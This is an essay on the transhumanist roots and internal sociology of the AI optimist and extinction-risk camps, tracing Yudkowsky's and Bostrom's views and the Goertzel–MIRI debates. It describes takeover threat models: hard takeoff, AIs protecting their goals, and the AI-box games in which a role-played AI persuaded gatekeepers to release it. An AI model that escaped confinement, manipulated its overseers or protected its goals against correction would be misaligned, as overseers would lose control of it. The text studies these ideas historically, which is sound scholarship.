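# AI optimists and believers in extinction risk: a divided community and its sociology

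## Who are the two camps, and what do they share?

AI optimists expect advanced artificial intelligence to solve humanity's main problems, and they want it soon. Believers in extinction risk think it has a substantial chance of ending humanity. Both camps grew largely out of transhumanism, a movement that hopes to use technology to overcome ageing, death and other human limits. Transhumanists took superhuman AI seriously when hardly anyone else did. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the two camps have argued in public, and the dispute now affects laws, companies and research funding.

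AI optimists and believers in extinction risk have read the same things, know the same people and have often drawn on the same donors. In the mid-1990s, the subscribers to one transhumanist mailing list included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later did more than almost anyone to spread the warning of extinction, Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Justen recounts in *A guide to the AI tribes* that Yudkowsky introduced Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel at a party in 2010, and that Thiel gave them their first major investment within weeks. Greg Brockman, later president of OpenAI, reportedly ran a reading group on Yudkowsky's web forum while he worked at the payments firm Stripe. Justen discloses that he himself works for a journalism centre that takes money from Coefficient Giving, one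 of the largest funders of work on AI risk.

So neither side can attribute the other's view to unfamiliarity with the idea. Both the hope and the fear appear in a version of the transhumanist movement's list of frequently asked questions, where Bostrom (2003) raised the prospect of ending disease and unwanted ageing, and a few lines later conceded that "even the survival of our species could be at risk".

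### The ideas they argue about

Humanity+, the movement's main membership organisation, now publishes that handbook as *What is Transhumanism?*, with a two-part definition that goes back to the philosopher Max More. The first part defines transhumanism as the movement that affirms "the possibility and desirability of fundamentally improving the human condition", above all through technologies that eliminate ageing and enhance human abilities. The second part adds the study of the "promises, and potential dangers" of those technologies. Someone who spends a career on the dangers is therefore still doing transhumanist work by the movement's own definition.

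Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, traces the anti-ageing movement's interest in computers to a theory of mind. Many transhumanists hold that a mind is at bottom a pattern of information, which could run on silicon as well as in a brain. If so, a person might survive death by moving to a computer, and a machine that was never a person might think and perhaps feel. Farman mentions a common distinction between "carbon-based" transhumanism, which focuses on improving bodies, and "silicon-based" transhumanism, which focuses on machine minds. Nearly everyone in the dispute about AI is closer to the second.

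The central concept is superintelligence, which Humanity+ defines as an intellect far better than the most gifted humans at almost everything, from original science to sound judgement and dealing with other people. A chess program that beats every human is nowhere near superintelligent, because it excels only at chess. A weak form of superintelligence would be a human mind running on faster hardware, thinking perhaps a thousand times faster than a person. A strong form would also be smarter in kind, as a human is smarter than a dog however fast the dog thinks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an earlier stage, a machine with roughly human ability in every area, though many writers use the two terms interchangeably.

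The singularity is the expected moment when machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term in 1993, but the statistician I. J. Good had described the mechanism in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that does it better than its human designers can build a better machine, which can build a still better one, faster each time. Humanity+ points out that people often use the word for two claims at once: that change will be abrupt, and that nobody can know what comes afterwards. The first does not imply the second. Transhumanists also differ widely on how probable the scenario is. The word has become less common, and Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, thinks its users came to prefer "intelligence explosion" and "AGI" in order to sound less fringe.

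An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Bostrom brought the term into use in 2002. The second half of the definition can include outcomes in which nobody dies. Humanity+, for example, counts it as an existential disaster if a superintelligence served only its programmers or the company that ordered it. Farman points out that, under Bostrom's definition, a catastrophe has also occurred if human life goes on but society permanently prevents people from becoming posthumans, beings whose capacities far exceed ours. Someone who does not share the transhumanist hope would hardly call that a catastrophe.

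Even the Humanity+ handbook, the official introduction to a movement with a reputation for cheerfulness, calls it "unduly optimistic" to put the chance of an existential disaster before posthumanity at less than 20 percent. That estimate covers nuclear war, engineered germs and nanotechnology as well as AI, and the handbook acknowledges that it has a large subjective element.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers or humanity want it to. Transhumanists at first spoke of "friendliness". Humanity+ asks that a superintelligence's top goal be friendliness to humans, and that its makers, before switching it on, make a strong case that doing so is safer than the alternatives. A very capable system that is merely indifferent to people could destroy them as a side effect of doing something else, much as builders destroy an anthill.

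### Who belongs to which group

A handful of names recur in this history, and most of the groups behind them overlap.

The Extropians were the first organised modern transhumanists. More and a collaborator who called himself Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and an institute in 1992. They coined "extropy" as an opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. They were libertarian and strongly optimistic, and "Perpetual Progress" headed their list of principles. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Legg joined their mailing list.

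The rationalists are the community that grew around Yudkowsky's writings and LessWrong, the forum he founded in 2009. They try to reason clearly and correct for cognitive biases, the systematic errors of human judgement. Many of them regard AI as the gravest danger of the century. Yudkowsky himself had earlier wanted the singularity to come as fast as possible.

Effective altruists try to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. The movement developed among philosophers at Oxford and at first focused mainly on global poverty. Longtermism grew out of it, and holds that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most, or among the most. Crary (2023) traces the term to the effective altruists Toby Ord and William MacAskill. In her account, longtermists see humanity at a crossroads between self-destruction and a glorious future, so preventing existential risks is their top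 priority.

Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible. Their best-known movement, effective accelerationism (e/acc), began online in late 2022 with a name meant to mock effective altruism. The most widely read statement of accelerationist views is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

Effective altruists and rationalists make up much of the extinction-risk camp, and accelerationists are the loudest AI optimists. But group membership is a poor guide to what a particular person believes. Some rationalists work at AI companies, and many AI optimists have never called themselves accelerationists.

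### What both camps accept

Under the disagreement lie three premises: that superintelligence is possible, that it may come soon, and that it will decide humanity's future.

If matter arranged as a brain can think, transhumanists see no law of nature that stops another arrangement from thinking better. Humanity+ supports this with a rough estimate of the brain's computing power. It multiplies about 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each, 100 firings a second, and ten computer instructions to represent each signal at each connection, which gives 10¹⁷ instructions per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked instead from the computing power needed to imitate the retina and arrived at 10¹⁴. If computing power doubles every 18 months, ten doublings cover this thousandfold difference in about 15 years, so people who disagreed about the brain could agree that adequate hardware was a matter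 of decades. They also granted that the software would be harder to predict, and the arithmetic does not show that a fast enough computer would be intelligent.

Humanity+ reported that the vast majority of transhumanists expected superintelligence in less than a hundred years, and that many expected it well within the first third of this century. This was a description of opinion in the movement, not a survey result, but it does show that short timelines predate ChatGPT.

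The third premise is that a superintelligence could take over invention, including the invention of its own successors, and so would tend to achieve whatever it aimed at. Optimists who believe this think each year of delay means deaths that the machine would have prevented, while believers in extinction risk who share the premise fear a single mistake that would leave nobody alive to correct it. The premise makes the dispute more heated because both arguments become stronger as people ascribe more power to the machine.

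In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare the two positions using Andreessen's manifesto and *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Andreessen writes that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology", and looks forward to abundance and perhaps to life among the stars. MIRI's staff expect a misaligned superintelligence to wipe humanity out, and call for governments to halt or strictly control its development. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that both treat the course of the technology as predetermined. This seems too strong for MIRI, since people who ask for an "off switch" believe that someone could still use it. A single text also cannot represent a whole camp, a limit that Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge by calling their analysis a snapshot.

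Some people hold weaker versions of these premises. Many business people are optimistic about AI because they expect better software and higher profits, and have no view on superintelligence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture that both camps share. They regard AI as a "normal" technology, transformative in the way electricity was, and think predictions of utopia and doom are equally misleading. Justen remarks that their essay has become a standard point of reference but has not produced a movement, since nobody hosts conferences or spends millions to spread its thesis.

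### Where AI ethics stands

AI ethics researchers study the harms AI systems cause now, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the exploitation of workers who prepare the data. Their field took shape in the mid-2010s, when researchers were finding racial bias in face recognition and in software that American courts used in sentencing. Its leading figures include Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell, Meredith Whittaker and Joy Buolamwini, and it has its own conferences and institutes.

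Most of these researchers reject the extinction-risk camp's premises, although newspaper readers could easily take the two groups for allies because both criticise AI companies and want regulation. They doubt that superintelligence is near or that the idea is coherent, and they object that talk of it draws attention from people whom existing systems already hurt. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) similarly argue in *AI going rogue?* that speculation about existential risk hinders the regulation of present harms, and that researchers should look less at the worst conceivable outcome and more at how society embeds AI. Gebru's institute, DAIR, wants communities to be free to refuse a harmful system even where it is technically feasible, which is a different goal from making the system safe.

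The labels add to the confusion. "AI safety" sounds as if it covers every effort to prevent harm from AI, including work on biased sentencing software, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, call this the simple and appealing account of the field. They show that many people in the field use the term more narrowly. In practice, "AI safety" has often meant the research programme of the extinction-risk camp and its sympathisers, and "AI ethics" has been the name for everyone else who worries about AI. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) describe the conflict between the two as apparent, and argue that views on AI are plural and do not divide into two groups. For example, the same person can worry about biased algorithms today and about losing control of AI later.

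Justen also describes a cultural difference between advocates of AI safety, who typically like technology in general and enjoy riding in driverless taxis, and critics on the ethics side, who tend to despise AI products altogether. This is one man's impression, but it fits the history. The extinction-risk camp fears something its founders once longed for, and it remains closer in taste and background to the AI optimists than to the AI ethicists.

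### The scholars and their disciplines

Few of the people who study this community are sociologists by training, so the word "sociologist" has to be taken broadly. Two exceptions, James Hughes and William Sims Bainbridge, are also transhumanists, and Hughes used to run the World Transhumanist Association.

Anthropologists have done much of the fieldwork. One of them, Farman, has studied people who arrange to have their bodies frozen after death. He counts only a handful of sustained anthropological studies of transhumanism, among them Jon Bialecki's on Mormon transhumanists, Anya Bernstein's on Russian ones and Jenny Huberman's on kinship and personhood. Robert Geraci, a religious studies scholar, published "Apocalyptic AI" in the *Journal of the American Academy of Religion* in 2008, and an essay for the Social Science Research Council discusses it. Apolline Taillandier is a political theorist.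 Gleiberman wrote her paper as a doctoral student in development policy at Antwerp, which helps to explain her interest in how transhumanist aims entered aid and charity.

Several of the main concepts come from science and technology studies, which examines how science and society shape each other. One is Sheila Jasanoff's "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared and publicly performed vision of the future that a technology is supposed to bring. Oldenburg, who works in the philosophy of AI, and Papyshev, who works in government and international relations, use this concept. Shazeda Ahmed trained in information studies, according to UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, and also draws on science and technology studies. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, she and her co-authors treat effective altruists, longtermists and students of existential risk as one "epistemic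 community", a network with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

Philosophers including Crary, Harding and Kirk-Giannini have joined in, as has Émile Torres. Torres and the computer scientist Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies that they treat as one bundle.

Almost none of these writers is neutral. Gleiberman calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism in the first line of her abstract, Farman regards transhumanist futures as a danger to people who are already vulnerable, and Gebru leads one of the parties to the dispute. Hughes and Bainbridge, by contrast, write as believers. Ahmed and her co-authors say they aim to describe the community, but they also want readers to examine its claims more critically as its influence grows.

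## How did people who wanted superintelligence come to fear it?

The early transhumanists argued by email, and many of their messages survive, so researchers can learn what they believed without relying on partisan scholars or the participants' memories. Some were discussing extinction years before anyone organised to prevent it. Yudkowsky, the best-known convert, at first wanted superintelligence even though he accepted that it might kill everyone.

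### Extropian optimism and its early doubters

More and Morrow were students at the University of Southern California when they launched *Extropy*. According to Bell and Taillandier's history of transhumanist political thought, *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), More drew on Nietzsche, the economist Friedrich Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand. He rejected all natural, moral and religious limits on self-transformation. Most Extropians also wanted to abolish the state and leave policing, defence and money to private contracts. Morrow proposed starting with free communities in international waters, and More hoped for better ones in space. They trusted reason and markets to cope with new technologies, and their plans gave nobody the power to stop a dangerous one.

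Worries about machine intelligence were older than the movement. When Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge quoted this passage, including the condition, in his 1993 essay, copied online as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. He thought superhuman intelligence might arise in computers, in networks, through closer links between people and machines, or through biology, and he counted human extinction among the possible results.

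In a foreword that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted to his fellow Extropians in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Vinge recalled that he too had wanted interstellar empires and "effective immortality". He wrote that all of it seemed possible, but that unbridled optimism had inescapable consequences. A writer who took the technology seriously also had to consider that it might leave humanity behind.

### Yudkowsky's first allegiance

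On 18 November 1996 Yudkowsky, then seventeen, announced a web page called "Staring Into the Singularity". He thought it futile to discuss life after the singularity, and offered readers an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" In *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, the literary scholar Lee Konstantinou quotes him writing in 1998: "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity." Yudkowsky did not know whether the singularity would upgrade people or take them apart for spare atoms, but if it came down to "Us or Them", he sided with Them.

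Yudkowsky explained how he had arrived at this in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, posted on 7 September 1998. He had once been sure that superintelligences, or "Powers", would be ethical, and had concluded that he would survive and become one. He was still sure they would be ethical, but he no longer thought that this would protect anyone, because even a Power with nothing to fear from humans might erase them for efficiency. He was willing to accept, as his only reward, a painful death for himself, those he loved and the whole human race. He wrote that his dedication would hardly change if the odds of such outcomes moved anywhere between 0 and 90 percent.

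Others on the list objected. Yudkowsky had remarked that people might not die after all, and a member writing as den Otter answered, "But we can't rely on that, can we?" Yudkowsky replied that nobody could assume a 90 percent chance, but that people could behave as if they had one, because the world was too unstable to offer a safer option. In December another member, Paul Hughes, wrote that his allegiance was to himself first, then to the part of humanity he cared about most, and only then to the singularity. Yudkowsky dismissed putting survival first as "genetic puppet strings". He denied proposing to exterminate anybody, saying only that extermination might turn out to be ethically correct and that he would leave the decision to a superintelligence. The early resistance to his view therefore owed a good deal to the self-interest of Extropians, who hoped to live forever and did not want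 a machine to kill them, however wise it was.

He also argued that speed was best for humanity. As technology advanced, he reasoned, it would take fewer resources to create a superintelligence or to destroy the world, until a single person with nanotechnology, the hoped-for ability to build things atom by atom, could do either. Delay would remove none of these dangers and would lengthen the period in which someone might use the weapons that already existed. A small, trustworthy group could not take control of the technology and wait, because it would need so many researchers that one of them would cheat.

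Max More expected human-level AI but thought an immediate jump to something drastically smarter, on which all this depended, was unlikely. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called this the best objection anyone had raised and answered it with a feedback argument. An AI's intelligence depends on its computing power and on how efficiently its code uses that power. A smarter AI can write more efficient code, which makes it smarter again. As a simplification, suppose that each unit of added intelligence lets the machine find improvements worth *r* further units. The total gain is then 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) when *r* is less than 1. At *r* = 0.5, the machine gains two units and stalls. When *r* is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. Yudkowsky called this threshold the "Transcend Point" and expected an AI to cross it once it understood its own architecture.

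He conceded that More could be right, since all humans operate at roughly the same level of intelligence, which might mark a bottleneck for every kind of mind. But he replied that human brains are wired by a much simpler biological process, not by people themselves, and that the limits of this process tell us little about a machine that rewrites itself. Even if an AI did stall at the human level, he thought it would stay there for at most ten years. In 1998 this was an argument for haste, but it later became a reason for caution, because a machine that improves so quickly leaves its makers little time to correct its goals.

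### An institute to build it

Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, already wrote as someone trying to prevent extinction. He defined failure as any event that sterilised the Earth and destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system, and he counted billions of deaths as at least a partial failure. But he feared nanotechnology rather than AI. He expected nanotechnology to lead to a short planet-wide war, and he saw AI as the way to prevent it. He wanted to finish building AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, to be sure it came first.

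The plan called for open-source software, a new AI industry and a nonprofit institute with wealthy backers in Silicon Valley. It also called for resisting regulation, and for moving to Australia or even China if American law became too inconvenient. He kept the Extropians' distrust of government even though he now had a cause larger than individual liberty.

A companion text, *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create a greater-than-human intelligence and works to that end. Yudkowsky hoped for endless life and growth for every human being. About 150,000 people died each day, he wrote, and delay would condemn many of the living to die of old age. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to stay alive. Yet he also imagined a "Shiva-Singularity", a superintelligence certain to exterminate humanity,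 and thought that everyone might still share it as a goal. Dying in the creation of something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war.

The *Principles* also mention the opposite opinion. Yudkowsky had seen transhumanists argue that nanotechnology was the key to the future and that a superhuman AI would inevitably exterminate humanity. He asked both sides not to sabotage each other, because a quarrel would give the advantage to people with less foresight. He wrote that trying to steer the future by suppressing technologies was like trying to steer a car by shooting out its tyres.

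Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now MIRI, on 27 July 2000. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's tax form gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". This complicates later accounts, which often say that the founders simply wanted to speed up AI. American charities file their returns after the year has ended, however, so the wording may date from some months after the founding.

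By the spring of 2001, the founders were pursuing both aims. In an announcement in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky said that the Singularity Institute was studying how to give an AI benevolent goals and had begun to promote the idea to other AI projects. Its long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching a "seed AI", a program able to improve itself until it became the first AI to surpass humans.

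### Friendly AI and the mistake he later described

The worry came soon after the founding. In *Making HAL Your Pal*, a *Wired* article dated 19 April, McCullagh (2001) reported that Yudkowsky had spent the previous eight months writing about what happens when computers become far smarter than people. He must have started in August 2000, within weeks of committing to build such a machine.

The result was Yudkowsky's book-length *Creating Friendly AI*, which won praise from enthusiasts of the technology. It includes endorsements from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who calls it the most intelligent writing on AI he has read in years, and Eric Drexler, the leading advocate of nanotechnology, who credits the institute with starting to fill a large blank in the picture of humanity's future.

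At this stage Yudkowsky saw a difficult engineering problem but no reason to stop. In the table of contents he circulated in April 2001, he marked regulation and relinquishment (agreeing not to develop a technology) with minus signs, and selective support for some projects over others with a plus. When he revised the *Principles* that month, he still thought humanity's best chance of survival was to create the singularity as fast as possible, and he kept the passage about the Shiva-Singularity.

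Yudkowsky described his change of mind in a series of autobiographical essays. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, an index to the series by Yudkowsky and Ruby, dates the change to roughly 2000–2003 and puts its final, "catastrophic" stage in 2003. In an essay republished by Read the Sequences, he traces his error to his boyhood. Adults told him that intelligence had nothing to do with being a good person, which he thought obviously false because nobody can explain even a simple moral dilemma to a chimpanzee. He reasoned that if understanding ethics takes intelligence, a superintelligence must be supremely moral. The flaw is that a mind can understand what is right without caring about it. He came to see that a superintelligence might pursue any goal, and that it would not adopt human morality unless its makers had built it to.

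His emails of 1998 show that he already accepted that a superintelligence might kill everyone, although his later essays can give the impression that he had at first overlooked the danger. In 1998 he thought that if a superintelligence did this, it would be right. After 2003 he no longer deferred to the machine's judgement and took humanity's side. He now thought the deaths would serve no purpose, because a badly designed machine could destroy humanity for the sake of a goal that nobody, on reflection, would value. So the probability he gave to extinction may have changed less than his opinion of it.

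Yudkowsky had also begun to test how people might lose control of an AI. In two "AI box" experiments in 2002, he played an AI confined to a computer, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who had to keep it there. Both gatekeepers let it out. Two games with volunteers from his own circle are weak evidence about real machines, but they did cast doubt on the idea that people could simply keep a superintelligence locked up.

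### Bostrom's shorter path

Nick Bostrom did not go through such a conversion. In 1998, while he was at the London School of Economics, he and several other Extropians founded the World Transhumanist Association. Bell and Taillandier explain that its members wanted to make transhumanism academically respectable and open it to people who were not libertarians. Bell and Taillandier find the argument about extinction in the association's literature as early as 1999, by which time the organised movement was discussing "species-destroying scenarios".

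Bostrom developed the argument in his 2002 paper on existential risks. People have learned to cope with most dangers by trial and error, helped by evolution and culture. Nobody can learn from an extinction, so humanity has to foresee and prevent a disaster from AI or nanotechnology the first time. Markets will not do this on their own, because protection that mainly benefits future generations earns little money now. In contrast to Morrow's vision of free communities at sea, Bostrom concluded that states must cooperate to stop dangerous technologies from spreading, and that the need to prevent humanity's destruction overrides the usual moral objection to violating a nation's sovereignty.

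He also no longer shared the Extropians' faith that progress would turn out well on its own. In 2004 he argued that undirected evolution might eliminate things that people value but that give no competitive advantage, such as leisure and play. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* calls transhumanism "a distinctly schismatic discourse" and observes that Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, both more influential than More, contradict his core tenets.

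Yet in Bell and Taillandier's account, Bostrom's route to global security also included superintelligence, combined with coordination between states and companies. He later described a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the highest level. It might be an AI, and it could enforce agreements that rival states would otherwise break. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003) he compared the harm of delaying the posthuman future with the harm of losing it. He went on to direct Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he studied human enhancement alongside the risks.

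### From boundless expansion to existential threat

Apolline Taillandier published two studies of these changes in 2021. In *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* she distinguishes three visions of the posthuman. The libertarian vision is of revolutionary change, and Max More fits it. The liberal vision is of gradual evolution through the ethical use of enhancement, and the World Transhumanist Association fits it. The conservative vision is of reducing existential risk so that intelligence and civilisation last, and Bostrom's 2002 paper fits it. People who hold this third vision are conservative in that they hope to preserve intelligence and its future. But they also want to redesign the human species, and the intelligence they preserve might be in bodies or machines that a traditional conservative would find appalling.

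Taillandier (2021) borrows Yudkowsky's title for *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* and asks who or what is supposed to bring about the posthuman future. She draws on mainly American sources since the 1960s about cryonics (freezing the dead for later revival), nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence. In a Promethean future, individuals remake themselves and accept no limit on their liberty to do so. A spontaneous future needs no planner, because markets use knowledge scattered among many people. A scalar future depends on reason, used to add up individuals' interests over the very long term. Extinction matters most in the scalar future, since it removes every later generation from the sum. Taillandier sees all of these futures as attempts to think about unprecedented change in the terms of postwar liberalism.

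This explains More and Bostrom well and shows that they disagreed about politics before they disagreed about AI. It fits the young Yudkowsky less well. When Hughes asked whether he would rather develop a higher intelligence within himself or have one imposed from outside, he answered that it made no difference to him. Once the intelligence existed, he had "handed over the responsibility". His answer leaves no role for free individuals, markets or a calculation of human interests. He moved closer to the scalar kind only later, with a 2004 proposal first called "Collective Volition", under which an AI would act on what humanity as a whole would want if it knew more and thought better.

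Taillandier's title may also suggest a neater sequence than the documents support. Vinge published his warning when *Extropy* was five years old, and libertarian transhumanism continued after Bostrom wrote about existential risk. The visions coexisted, often on the same mailing lists.

### Did the fear replace the hope?

Hope for superintelligence and fear of it usually appear together in what these people wrote at the time. The mailing list SL4, around which the Singularity Institute formed, started in February 2000, and Maisonneuve (2010), a Canadian magazine, describes its early discussions as "intense anxiety mixed with excited anticipation". Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with machines and thrive, published a short introduction to Friendly AI, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), on his website. In 2004 the Singularity Institute's *The SIAI Voice* announced a campaign called "3 Laws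 Unsafe", timed for the release of the film *I, Robot*, to argue that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics would not keep people safe. That summer the institute also sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's annual conference. According to Timelines Wiki, the institute's official purpose was still to create a friendly, self-improving AI until 2006, three years after Yudkowsky's final change of mind.

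Alexander Thomas argues in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* that any inquiry which rated the dangers of enhancement technologies above their benefits would seem to contravene transhumanist ideology. His argument fits the Extropians better than Bostrom, who feared extinction partly because it would deprive humanity of its posthuman future. Gleiberman suspects that the turn to safety was strategic, but the early emails at least show that Yudkowsky discussed extinction with fellow enthusiasts when doing so could only make his cause less attractive.

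Fear eventually replaced the haste. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had counted regulation as a negative in 2001, was campaigning in 2023 for a halt to advanced AI. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published a book that calls for a worldwide ban on frontier AI research. Konstantinou points out that they still believe a safe superintelligence would be desirable, and that humans might one day find a way to build it if they first re-engineered themselves to be more intelligent.

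## What do the two camps disagree about?

AI optimists and believers in extinction risk often argue about three questions at once: how likely a catastrophe is, whether delay or haste would do more harm, and whether machines replacing humanity would be a loss. An answer to one does not settle the others. Someone can think a catastrophe unlikely and still want to wait because so much is at stake. In 1998, Yudkowsky thought a catastrophe likely and did not mind.

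### How likely is a catastrophe?

Ben Goertzel criticized the Singularity Institute despite his ties to it. He had praised Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* and held the title of director of research at the institute, which in 2008 had helped fund OpenCog, his open-source project to build a general AI. But in 2010, readers influenced by the institute filled the comments on his blog with hopes that OpenCog would fail. One wrote that going ahead without complete certainty of safety amounted to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel answered in an essay that also appeared on the website of the IEET, a transhumanist think tank.

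He called his target the institute's "Scary Idea": anyone who builds an advanced AGI without a design that is provably safe will very probably bring about an involuntary end to the human race. Goertzel accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case. His quarrel was with "very probably". He could find no careful statement of the argument anywhere, so he put one together himself from four premises:

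- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values may quickly drift towards something that has no respect for them.
- Once an AI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, in which it improves itself so fast that people have little hope of stopping it.
- A hard takeoff that does not begin with a provably friendly design will very probably produce a machine that does not respect humans' right to exist.

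Goertzel thought the conclusion followed if one accepted the premises. He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether broad intelligence might bring some sense of connection to other beings. He did not believe that human values are fragile, since they have changed throughout history, already take many forms, and seem fairly robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after a machine had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress up to that point to be gradual. He had no strong opinion about how such a takeoff would end, and thought researchers would have to experiment with early systems to find out.

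He also doubted that anyone could prove a powerful AI safe. A proof about a mathematical computer might not hold for a physical one, because physicists still revise the laws that govern it. Nobody knows how to turn the everyday notion of safety into a goal precise enough for a proof. He suspected that any system that has to be intelligent with limited computing power will be partly unpredictable. GOLEM, his own candidate for a provably safe design, would have needed far too much computing power to build. If he was right, the Scary Idea amounted to a demand that nobody build AGI.

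Goertzel preferred to have researchers build artificial toddlers, robot butlers and video game characters, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then choose to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to keep dangerous technologies in check. He worried much more about malicious people getting hold of these early systems than about the systems themselves.

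Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director, took up the challenge in 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins with the two men's points of agreement. Both thought that involuntary death is bad and that the right technology can prevent it. They also expected AGI this century and thought it might destroy humanity or be the best thing that ever happened to it.

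Goertzel and Muehlhauser disagreed about whether a very intelligent machine could have a very stupid goal. Goertzel's example was a machine whose goal was to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser replied that intelligence puts no limit on a mind's goals, as Yudkowsky had concluded years before. He argued that people find the Mickey Mouse goal stupid because they judge it by their own goals, which the machine would not do. He also thought the machine would be unlikely to change its goal. For this he relied on the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had argued that advanced AIs would tend to protect their goals, since a machine that gives up a goal is less likely to achieve it.

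Goertzel made an engineering argument that pursuing an explicit goal takes a lot of computation, so real intelligent systems probably depend largely on processes that no explicit goal controls. Their goals can also drift as they deal with the world. He expected them to drift away from Mickey Mouse, because that goal seemed to him out of harmony with the cosmos. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, and pointed out that the institute, which paid people to think about such things, had none for the opposite. Such drift is not obviously good news, however, because it can also take a machine away from a friendly goal.

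The underlying disagreement was about how far to trust abstract reasoning. Muehlhauser thought that good thinking approximates an ideal set by probability theory and decision theory, and that science succeeds because it does this too. Goertzel used probability theory in his own software, but he knew of no theorem showing that a mind with very limited computing power should reason that way. He was therefore less willing to draw confident conclusions about superintelligence from a model of a perfectly rational agent.

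Goertzel also recalled a 2010 class at Rutgers University where he asked Anna Salamon, who belonged to the institute's circle, why an AGI built without a theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. She replied that a mind picked at random would almost certainly be unfriendly. He objected that nobody proposes to build a random mind. He would give an AGI a roughly human-like architecture and friendly-looking goals, and raise it carefully among people. By his account, Salamon then said that the risk was still not zero and that, with so much at stake, it was better to be safe than sorry. Goertzel considered this a retreat into platitude, but it is a separate argument, which can hold even if disaster is unlikely, provided that caution doesn't require giving up much.

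Muehlhauser publicly conceded that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He promised to write up whatever he still believed after trying to formalise it. In the meantime he pointed to a paper he had written with Salamon, which claimed that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion "could destroy everything we value". Goertzel agreed with most of that paper and found it a little dull. His dispute with the institute was over the stronger claim that such an explosion "almost certainly will" do so.

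Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the case for danger at book length. In a review article also titled *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) wrote that Bostrom had shown terrible outcomes were possible, but that people often discussed the arguments as if they had shown such outcomes to be likely. He also thought the danger came from machines designed to maximise a reward, not from AI in general. He preferred an account of "open-ended intelligence", in which a mind keeps reorganising itself and its goals in contact with a changing environment. His optimism did not depend on slow progress, since he expected human-level AI within one or two decades and thought a world-transforming singularity would follow in well under 16 years, the gap that Kurzweil had predicted.

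Yudkowsky and Soares gave the argument its best-known form in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They start from how companies train AI, which partly answers Goertzel's complaint about random minds. The standard method, gradient descent, adjusts the numbers inside a neural network little by little until its output scores well. It selects for behaviour, and many different motives can produce the same behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution. Nobody who knew only that natural selection favours survival and offspring would have predicted that humans would love ice cream. They conclude that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict" and almost certainly at odds with human ones. They argue that an AI stronger than humanity would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. They add that engineers can test their methods only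 on systems too weak to do this, and that the methods must work the first time on one that is strong enough.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate human work, replied in November with *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They reject the comparison with evolution and argue that you do get what you train for. Natural selection can act only on the genome, which holds little information compared with a brain and nothing a person learns in life. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network directly, so it is more like a child's learning than the evolution of a species. Someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will predictably condemn it too.

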